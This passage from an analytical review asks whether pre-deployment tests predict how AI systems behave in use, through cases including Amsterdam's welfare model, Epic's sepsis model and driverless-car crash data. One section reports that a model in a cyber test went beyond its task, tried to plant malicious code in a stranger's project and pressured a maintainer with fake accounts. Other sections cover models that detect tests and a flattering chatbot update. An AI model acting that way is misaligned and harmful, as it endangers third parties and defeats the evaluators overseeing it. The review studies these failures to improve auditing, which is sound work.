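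*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, separates perceptual tasks, such as spotting something in an image, from open-ended reasoning about a patient. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both perceptual tasks. This distinction can only be part of the explanation, because reading X-rays is also perceptual, and Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. MASAI used the AI's score to reorganise radiologists' work as well as to advise them.

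An auditor can check some of these conditions before launch by finding out who supplies the model's input, what happens automatically after a high score, and whether users share the goal the model was built for. It is harder to predict how often people will take good advice. Penda's staff tested AI Consult extensively before launch, but learned only afterwards how many red alerts clinicians would leave unresolved.

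## Whether test results hold after deployment

Even a test with real users covers only the cases, users and model version that the auditors had at the time. Anyone who relies on the result assumes that later cases will be similar. Liu and colleagues warn buyers of predictive systems against this assumption. Vendors usually develop a model for a different population, task or setting, so their performance figures may not apply where the buyer uses it.

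### How cases change

Suppose a model gets 5% of younger patients and 20% of older patients wrong. If 80% of the test cases are younger patients, the measured error rate is 8%. In a hospital where only 30% are younger, the same model will get 15.5% wrong. This is a simple case of distribution shift, and an auditor can correct for it before launch by reweighting the two error rates to match the new hospital's mix of ages.

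The base rate can also change. If true cases still look like the old true cases, and other cases like the old other cases, the correction is again simple. Let b be the base rate in the training data and b′ the base rate in use. A predicted probability p should then become p′, where

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)].

A change in what the records mean is much harder to deal with. Suppose a benefits office used to find many errors in claims from people with two addresses, and then simplifies its rules on shared housing. Two addresses may no longer suggest an error, but the auditor can't learn that from the old data and needs new cases with known results.

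### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations. It gave journalists unusual access to the system. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives their account, and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published the technical analysis.

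The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It didn't use gender, age or nationality, and the designers tried to avoid facts that would stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

People whom caseworkers have already chosen to investigate are not typical applicants. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but the caseworkers' ordinary process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Suppose the true base rates were 50% in the training data and 7% among applicants, and the scores were well calibrated on the training data. By the formula above, a score of 0.56 would mean a 9% chance that an application deserved investigation. To flag only people with at least a 56%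 chance, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

The city also had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
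| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of these measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but a flag was more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch. The figures imply that investigators judged about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% of the others to deserve investigation. With base rates that far apart, a model generally can't equalise all the measures at once. Amsterdam chose the share of all applicants wrongly flagged as its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

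Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch and Western applicants more often.

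To repair the model, the data scientists changed how much each training case counted. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among the remaining cases they did the reverse. This weakened the association in the training data between a non-Western background and errors. After retraining, the gap in wrongful flags between nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

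By early 2023, internal tests had put the model's accuracy 20% above the caseworkers'. The city stated in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications over a few months that year.

| | More likely to be wrongly flagged, by nationality | More likely to be wrongly flagged, by sex |
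|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, before the pilot | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Investigations rose instead of falling, and the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The team asked for about another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

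Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting could leave other biases in place. To critics like de Zwart, the pilot shows that the tests did not predict how the model would behave in live use. Amsterdam had consulted experts, tested for bias, repaired the bias it found and tested again, yet the improvement did not last. But the city had also promised to check whether the model worked, and it ended the project when it found that the model did not. The staged process can therefore also be seen as a success, because it confined the fault to a pilot.

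Both readings are fair, though the excess of investigations was more predictable than the change in bias. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. Flags can be counted before any investigation finishes, so a silent run on incoming applications in early 2023 would probably have exposed the problem within weeks, without subjecting applicants to real investigations as the pilot did.

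The change in bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 98 of the men and 120 of the women. It would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 14 people. The bias in the pilot also matches the caseworkers' own, and the city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation, so investigators' judgements may account for part of the change. A longer pilot might have settled this, but it would have led to more needless investigations.

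Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uncomfortable with this because nobody had held the old process to the same standard.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a hospital software company, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In a study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

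The model raised alerts in 6,971 of those stays, or 18%, and 843 of the flagged patients, about 12%, had sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, so about one in 38 flagged patients had sepsis that doctors hadn't already treated promptly. The model missed 67% of all sepsis cases.

Much of the drop in AUC came from changes in how sepsis was defined and which scores were counted. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis, and when. It could also use antibiotic orders as an input, which let it score well by detecting that treatment had begun. The Michigan team used a clinical definition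 and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was correct under Epic's definition of sepsis.

The Epic sepsis model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models tended to perform worse and less consistently in outside studies than in the company's own. TechTarget gives the review's pooled AUC for the sepsis model as 0.65.

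Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Each hospital system can now train the model on its own past patients before using it, which should reduce the effect of differences between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores.

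| AUC | Epic's own tests | Michigan, 2021 study | Wong and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | not tested |
| Version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | not tested | 0.82–0.92 | 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis |

Epic's figures for the second version held up, even over time in Boston. The hospitals there had trained the model on patients from early 2023 and ran it between March and August 2024. Dutta and colleagues checked its performance week by week and found no decline.

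In Wong and colleagues' study the model was live, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics. The researchers used those orders to help identify sepsis, so alerts could inflate the model's measured accuracy. The rate of sepsis didn't change when the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that the effect was small, and the silent run in Boston avoided it entirely. But when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a lactate test, which they often do when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The new version still seems to get some of its accuracy from the doctors' own suspicions.

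The hospitals needed different cut-offs even though the AUC was steady. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The results exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on their scores. In one system, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

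Other sepsis models have also performed well outside the health systems that developed them. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke Health's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 emergency department visits at another health system. Its AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960.

The sepsis studies suggest that the 2021 failure was due more to a bad test than to a general weakness of testing before deployment. If a hospital tests for the right thing using data from its own recent patients, the result can hold for at least a year or so. The hospital needs to repeat the test, however, because more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the model in August 2025.

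### The evaluation gap in language models

A sepsis model receives the same few kinds of measurements from every hospital. But people can type anything into a chatbot, so testers have no fixed population of cases to sample from.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before deployment and how they perform in the real world. According to the report, benchmark scores don't reliably predict behaviour, and people use the models for so many things that testers can't anticipate every failure. It also cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

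Even a small change in a safety test can alter the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined the format of these tests, including whether the model picks from multiple-choice answers or writes its own, and whether it answers directly or works inside the software that turns it into an agent. Measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. Some models were far more sensitive to the format than others, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from every score. If a company tests a model as a chatbot and then sells it as an agent, the test results may not apply to the agent.

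A model can also do well in testing and fail after deployment because no test covered the problem. The best-known example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's tests, and users had liked it in a small live comparison, though some expert testers had felt that its manner was slightly off. OpenAI later explained that none of its release checks specifically tested for flattery and that it had released the update because of the good results.

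Distribution shift explains little of this, since the people in the live comparison were ordinary ChatGPT users. The tests didn't check for flattery, and the comparison measured approval, which flattery tends to raise. The case therefore shows that some real-world measurements can miss a fault, as tests can. Once someone had thought of testing for flattery, the test would have been easy to build, for example by giving the model terrible business plans and counting how many it praised.

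### Models that recognise tests

A language model may detect signs that a situation is artificial and act differently, whereas a sepsis model gives a patient the same score whether or not anyone is auditing it. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, placed an AI agent in a sealed-off environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. The institute reports that, although it had taken steps to hide its identity, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of the operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

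Let s be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test. If it misbehaves at rate m₁ when it suspects one and m₀ when it doesn't, the tester measures

s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₀.

Suppose two models both misbehave 10% of the time when they don't suspect a test and 1% of the time when they do. The older model suspects a test in half of its test runs and the newer one in 90%. The tester will measure a misbehavior rate of 5.5% for the older model and 1.9% for the newer one, and may report a large improvement. If neither model suspects a test in ordinary use, users will see no improvement, because both models will misbehave 10% of the time.

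An incident in July 2026 showed how hard this makes it to interpret test results. UK AISI was measuring the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access switched on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

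During the incident, the model described the people it was targeting as being part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They replayed the situation from just before the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. In each replay, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

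After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked as often as before, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm.

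Tests that grade a model's answers to questions may not predict its conduct, because a model can give the right answer and then do the opposite during a long task. Tests of conduct can also mislead if the model suspects that it is being tested. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, behaved much better in the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its behaviour. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' conduct.

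A model that suspects it is being tested may be more careful if it thinks someone is checking its ethics, but it can also behave worse if it thinks its targets are imaginary and sees no reason to hold back. Mythos 5 justified attacking real people by deciding that they were simulated, and Claude models made a similar mistake in break-ins during company-run tests. Testers therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model knew it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence, and they point out that some models say they are in a simulation even when they are in real use.

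### Tests closer to use

Defenders of pre-deployment audits reply that these are faults in particular tests, and that auditors can make tests more like real use. Their strongest evidence is the second version of the sepsis model. Hospitals trained it on their own patients, researchers tested it on live records, and Epic's estimates were about right.

For language models, auditors can follow *Safety Under Scaffolding* and test a model in every set-up customers will use. They can also give a new model the opening of real conversations that people had with the old one and grade its next reply. Because these conversations are real, they look realistic and reflect what people ask. The method works less well for long exchanges, because the user's later messages were replies to the old model.

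The evidence on whether realistic tests predict later behaviour is less encouraging than it is for sepsis. For example, Bean and colleagues' simulated patients poorly predicted how real users would do. The institute's replays did reproduce Mythos 5's conduct, so a simulation can bring out behaviour that also occurs in reality. However, the researchers built the replays from a record of the real incident, so they knew what to look for.

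Anthropic added a 24-hour review of the behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, before letting its own staff use it widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, by Anthropic's account, the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use inside the company. Long tasks on networked computers were hard to imitate in a short test. The institute still considers testing before deployment necessary, but wants developers to rely mainly on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

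A longer review might have caught more. But as models take on tasks that last days, realistic tests take days too, and eventually become hard to distinguish from small deployments. The defenders' reply is therefore convincing for a model that scores patients every 15 minutes, but only partly convincing for an agent that works on a task for days.

### Putting forecasts on record

Auditors could find out how well tests predict later results by publishing forecasts before launch and comparing them with the first six months of use. For a predictive system like Smart Check, they would forecast the share of people it will flag, the share of flags that will be correct and the gaps between groups, once from held-out data and once from a silent run. After auditors had done this for a few dozen systems, agencies would know how far to trust each type of test and which kinds of error to expect. If only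 the forecasts from silent runs proved accurate, a law that required only held-out tests would require the wrong evidence.

For a language model, the developer would list behaviours, such as praising a harmful plan or claiming to have done work the model hasn't done, and give a 90% range for how often each will occur. After release, outside reviewers would grade a random sample of real conversations by the same criteria. If about nine in ten of the observed rates fell within their ranges, and the ranges were narrow enough to be useful, the tests would deserve much more trust than they get now. The reviewers would also count serious problems that nobody had listed, as happened with flattery in 2025.

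Auditors could check whether a model recognises tests by giving it a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asking it to tell them apart. An AUC near 0.5, the level expected from guessing, would make it hard to argue that the model had behaved well only because it spotted the test, though a model might hide its ability to tell the difference. To estimate the rate of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations to within 20% either way, auditors would need about a million graded conversations.

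## Whether outcomes can be measured and traced to the system

Publishing forecasts before launch is worthwhile only if someone can later measure what happened. Auditors also have to work out how much of it the system caused. Both tasks are often harder than testing a model, which is the main practical objection to relying on outcome audits.

### Ways to get a comparison

A trial can randomly assign individual cases to be decided with or without the system's output, as the Dane County trial of risk scores did for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. The researchers then followed the defendants for two years. Liu and colleagues report that seeing the score made little difference to decisions overall, though it made them more lenient for women.

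Even in this design, the strongest of all, judges may apply what they learn from the scores to cases without them, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the effect. Judges may also pay more attention to a score that appears in only some cases than to one that is always there. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) points out that a defendant re-enters the trial only after another arrest, which may depend on the judge's first decision. Earlier analyses counted only first arrests, which keeps the comparison fair but ignores what happens when people return to court.

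A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole groups, such as all of a clinician's patients or all the pupils in a school, so staff don't have to switch between using the system and ignoring it. But it needs more people than a trial that assigns individuals, because people in the same group tend to be alike and each one adds less information.

If an agency plans to give the system to every office, it can phase the rollout and draw lots for the order. The offices still waiting serve as the comparison group. That group disappears when the last office starts, so the design can't measure effects that take years to appear. If managers choose the order, the best-run offices may go first, and auditors may then attribute the effects of good management to the system.

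When staff act on a cut-off, an auditor can use regression discontinuity, the design behind the Wisconsin estimate, which compares people just above the cut-off with people just below it. Wheeler's *Regression Discontinuity Designs* illustrates it with simulated patients who get a caseworker if their predicted risk of diabetes is above 30%. In the simulation, every 10 points of risk add $500 to a patient's medical costs, and a caseworker saves $500. Patients with a 40% risk cost $4,500 on average and those with a 20% risk cost $4,000, so a simple comparison would suggest that caseworkers raise costs. At the cut-off, the average drops from $4,500 to $4,000, which matches the true saving of $500.

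As in Wisconsin, the estimate applies only to people near the cut-off. It can also be wrong if staff alter scores to move people across the cut-off. Liu and colleagues cite research in which child-welfare caseworkers manipulated an algorithm's inputs to get the result they wanted. The auditor also needs the original scores, but when Wheeler looked for real criminal justice data to use as an example, he found that many agencies had saved only the categories low, medium and high.

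Comparing results before and after launch is the cheapest design but also the weakest, because it can't separate the system's effect from that of anything else that changed at the time, such as New Jersey's move away from money bail. An auditor can improve it by subtracting the change in a similar place that didn't adopt the system (difference-in-differences). Suppose the share of honest claims abandoned rises from 0.8% to 2.1% in a county with a new model, and from 0.8% to 1.2% in a neighbouring county without one. The estimated effect is 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9 percentage points. This assumes that, without the model, the share would have changed by the same amount in both counties, which nobody can check directly.

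### How many people it takes

Even a perfect comparison needs enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a bad outcome from p₁ to p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a trial needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. Suppose that treatment fails for 2.0% of patients, as it did in the control group of the AI Consult trial, and that a tool lowers this to 1.6%. A clinic would be glad of a fifth fewer failures. But the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0353 / 0.000016, or about 17,300 people in each group.

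Clustering raises the required number of patients further. Let m be the number of patients each clinician sees, and let ρ measure how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (no more alike than other patients' outcomes) to 1 (identical). The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 91 patients per clinician, roughly the number in the AI Consult trial, and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is 1.9. Each group would then need about 33,000 patients and 360 clinicians, whereas the AI Consult trial had 103 clinicians in total.

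When a harm is very rare, an auditor may have only a long run of uses in which nothing went wrong. If the harm occurs in a share p of uses, the chance of seeing none in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 with that confidence takes about 300,000 uses without harm.

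That calculation assumes that someone notices every harm. If the auditor learns of only one in ten, it takes 3 million uses. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users passes that number very quickly, so the rarity of harms is a smaller obstacle for a chatbot than for a system used in a county court, provided that someone checks what happened to the users.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes appear in the records. Similarly, banks don't find out whether the people they turned down would have repaid a loan.

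If judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants with the same high score, and police arrest 120 of those 600 for new crimes, the recorded rearrest rate is 20%. If all 400 jailed defendants would also have been arrested if released, the rate for the whole group would be 52%. If none of them would have been, it would be 12%. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't narrow that range.

The standard corrections give extra weight to released defendants who resemble the jailed ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that these corrections often fail, even when the records contain everything the judge knew. For example, if judges never release a certain kind of defendant, there are no similar released defendants to give more weight to. The paper proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes using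 cases where experts consistently make the same decision. But if all the judges share a prejudice, the filled-in outcomes will reproduce it.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes research that uses disagreement between judges instead. Some courts assign cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants and police rearrest 12 of them, while a lenient judge releases 90 and police rearrest 24. The 30 extra releases led to 12 extra arrests, a rate of 40%, twice the 20% rate among those the strict judge released. This calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. It also can't be used to estimate the rearrest rate for the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jails.

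*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which argues that there are limits to how well risk tools can predict rare violence, also estimates risk from released defendants. It answers the objection that jailed defendants may be more dangerous with a dilemma for the tools' defenders. If jailed defendants are far more dangerous, judges can already identify them without an algorithm. If an algorithm can't predict better than judges among released defendants, whose outcomes are known, there is little reason to trust its predictions about jailed ones. The second argument is weak because judges tend to jail the most obviously dangerous defendants, which makes the people they release harder to tell apart. A tool could therefore predict poorly among released defendants and still predict well across all defendants.

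Other outcomes arrive too late to be much use. A parole board that predicts reoffending within three years has to wait three years to check its first predictions in full.

Some harms are never recorded, such as those to the honest claimants who gave up in the benefits office. Harm may also occur outside the decision under audit. Liu and colleagues mention pre-trial scores that influence plea bargaining, an effect that an audit of bail decisions would leave out. Measuring outcomes can even distort them. For example, a hospital can move up a ranking based on patient outcomes by avoiding high-risk patients.

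### Crashes per mile

Many systems already generate incident reports, but *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating them as ready-made outcome data. Regulators collect these reports mostly to spot faults or check compliance. Even an accurate report may not help show whether one system is safer than another, or safer than a person. The paper makes its argument through a case study of driverless cars and presents no new data.

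California made companies report how many miles their self-driving test cars drove and how often they disengaged, or passed control from the software to a human driver. A company could get a low disengagement rate by testing on easy roads, and the reports left out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. Federal rules, in force since 2021, require companies to report crashes but not miles, so a company with more cars may report more crashes even if each car is safer. Lin and colleagues consider studies that divide crashes by miles to be stronger evidence, but only for the roads and conditions those studies cover.

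The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, examined 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024. According to its study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about 22% were judged serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Waymo had 89 of these crashes, Cruise had 50, Zoox had 10 and other companies had 10. Only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. It had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles with no human driver, or 1.3 per million miles. That was 68% below the human rate in the same cities, which works out at about 4 per million.

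Nobody outside Cruise can calculate its cars' crash rate, because only the company knows how many miles they drove. Fifty crashes in 10 million miles would be a higher rate than human drivers have, while 50 in 25 million miles would be half the human rate.

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, 82% below a human benchmark of 3.77. The company raised the benchmark because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

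The benchmark also varies widely by city. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a car with a rate of three would look very safe in San Francisco and dangerous in Phoenix. The result also depends on which crashes are counted. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes over a longer period.

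Empty driverless cars also distort injury comparisons, because they have nobody inside to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that more than half of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. They probably also explain some of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, but they can't explain a fall in property damage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower.

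Jang also compared the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, which doesn't require mileage data. A language model sorted the written crash descriptions by type. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human-driven cars. The language model got the type right only 74% of the time, but correcting for its errors made this difference larger. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. However, a car that had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so the mix can't show whether driverless cars crash less often.

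The companies write these descriptions themselves and often leave things out. Of 512 crashes for which the standard form named a police agency, at least 237 had a description that didn't mention the police.

With driverless cars, auditors can learn a lot about outcomes without a randomised trial, because the cars log every mile, crashes are hard to miss, and the police keep records of human drivers' crashes. But human drivers in general may be the wrong comparison. If passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber, the cars should be compared with Uber's drivers. Most other AI systems have worse records of outcomes. A chatbot company can count conversations, but it usually can't see what users do afterwards.

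### What auditors are allowed to see

The organisation that runs a system usually holds the records and decides what to share. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits in which the organisation shared too little. They trained one model to predict which of about 26,000 people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and another to predict which New Yorkers had public health insurance. They audited each model for racial bias, first with good data and then with various kinds of damaged or incomplete data.

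Small samples could make a model seem biased against the wrong group. The parole model was 7 percentage points more likely to label Black people than white people as future reoffenders. With samples of 1,000 records, more than 10% of results showed a bias against white people instead, and with samples of 500, a quarter did.

Missing variables also misled the auditors. The results for the insurance model became unreliable once two or three of the least important variables were missing, and an auditor who doesn't know which variables the model uses may not realise that any are missing. The worst results came from synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the real ones and that an organisation can share to protect people's privacy. These data understated every disparity, and one method of producing them made the model appear to treat both groups equally whether or not it did.

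Simple tables of each group's correct and incorrect predictions worked well if they covered enough people, even with random noise added to protect individuals. A Dutch human rights institute used only such tables to examine the algorithm in the childcare benefits scandal, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

But with tables, auditors can answer only the questions that someone thought to ask in advance. All these simulated audits also compared a model's predictions across groups, which is easier than finding out what happened to people afterwards. To learn whether a benefits model drove people into debt, an auditor would have to link the agency's files to other records, and gaps in either could distort the result.

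### One set of records, two verdicts

Better access to data would not have ended the dispute over COMPAS, although Zaccour and colleagues suggest that poor access is largely to blame for such disputes. ProPublica's data may have lacked some of the tool's inputs, but the two sides also made different comparisons. ProPublica counted how many defendants with no new arrest had a high-risk label, while the developer counted how many defendants with the same score had a new arrest.

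These two measures conflict when the groups have different base rates. In the invented example below, the tool flags 60% of the people in each group whom police later rearrest, and 60% of its flags in each group are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defendants with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Defendants flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
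| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of defendants with no new arrest who have a flag | 40% | 17% |

The tool is fair by the developer's measure, because a flag indicates the same risk in both groups, but ProPublica's measure makes it biased, since people in Group A who stay out of trouble are more than twice as likely to have been flagged as those in the other group.

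The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let b be a group's base rate, v the share of flags that are right, and s the share of true cases that the tool flags. The false positive rate is then

b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × s.

When two groups have different base rates and a tool sometimes flags people wrongly, equal values of v and s for both groups mean that the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. A developer can then equalise the false positive rates only by letting v or s differ between the groups.

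More outcome data can't settle whether it is worse for a flag to mean different things in different groups or for blameless people in one group to be wrongly flagged more often. Someone has to decide which measure matters more, and an auditor can at least get that decision in writing before seeing the results. Neither measure shows how much of the difference between 500 and 300 arrests comes from closer policing of Group A.

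### Planning the records in advance

Defenders of outcome audits can reply that many of these problems come from poor planning. Lin and colleagues want developers and regulators to decide before launch which claims they will need to test and what records they will need, because the information may be impossible to recover later. The benefits office would need to save each benefit claim's exact score, the version of the model, whether staff saw the score and what they did next. It would also need to count all benefit claims, not just those that led to complaints. Saving exact scores would cost the office almost nothing and make a regression discontinuity study possible.

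An agency can also select some cases at random. If an employment office has 50 places left on a course and 80 people with the same score, it can draw lots and use those who miss out as a comparison group. Liu and colleagues cite an early study that used this design to evaluate compulsory services for unemployed people. The benefits office could check a small random sample of the claims that its model doesn't flag, to find the errors the model misses. It could also keep a random 5% of claims under the old rule to keep a comparison group.

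Random checks burden honest claimants, and randomisation is harder to justify in a court than in a welfare office. Few people would accept a lottery to decide who goes to jail, but the Dane County trial shows that a court can randomise whether a judge sees a score.

Outside auditors also need a right to see the records. IIHS could check Waymo's safety only because Waymo chose to publish its mileage. Zaccour and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms and requires a platform to justify any refusal. They see the Act as a possible model for public agencies, whose systems it doesn't cover. Lin and colleagues describe a tension between access and independence, because the company with the best data also has a stake in the result.

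Such planning would solve the problems of missing scores, missing counts and lost comparison groups, but it would help much less with harms that are very rare or take years to appear.

### Checking the cheaper methods

Researchers could use existing randomised trials to test how far cheaper, non-randomised designs can be trusted. They would give a separate team only the records that an ordinary agency keeps, and ask it to estimate the system's effect without knowing the trial's result. The team might compare results before and after launch, or people on either side of a cut-off. If its estimates were close to the trials' results for most systems, agencies could audit outcomes without randomising. If they were often far off, a law requiring outcome audits would also have to require randomisation. The trials would need to be large, because a result as uncertain as Wisconsin's is compatible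 with almost any estimate.

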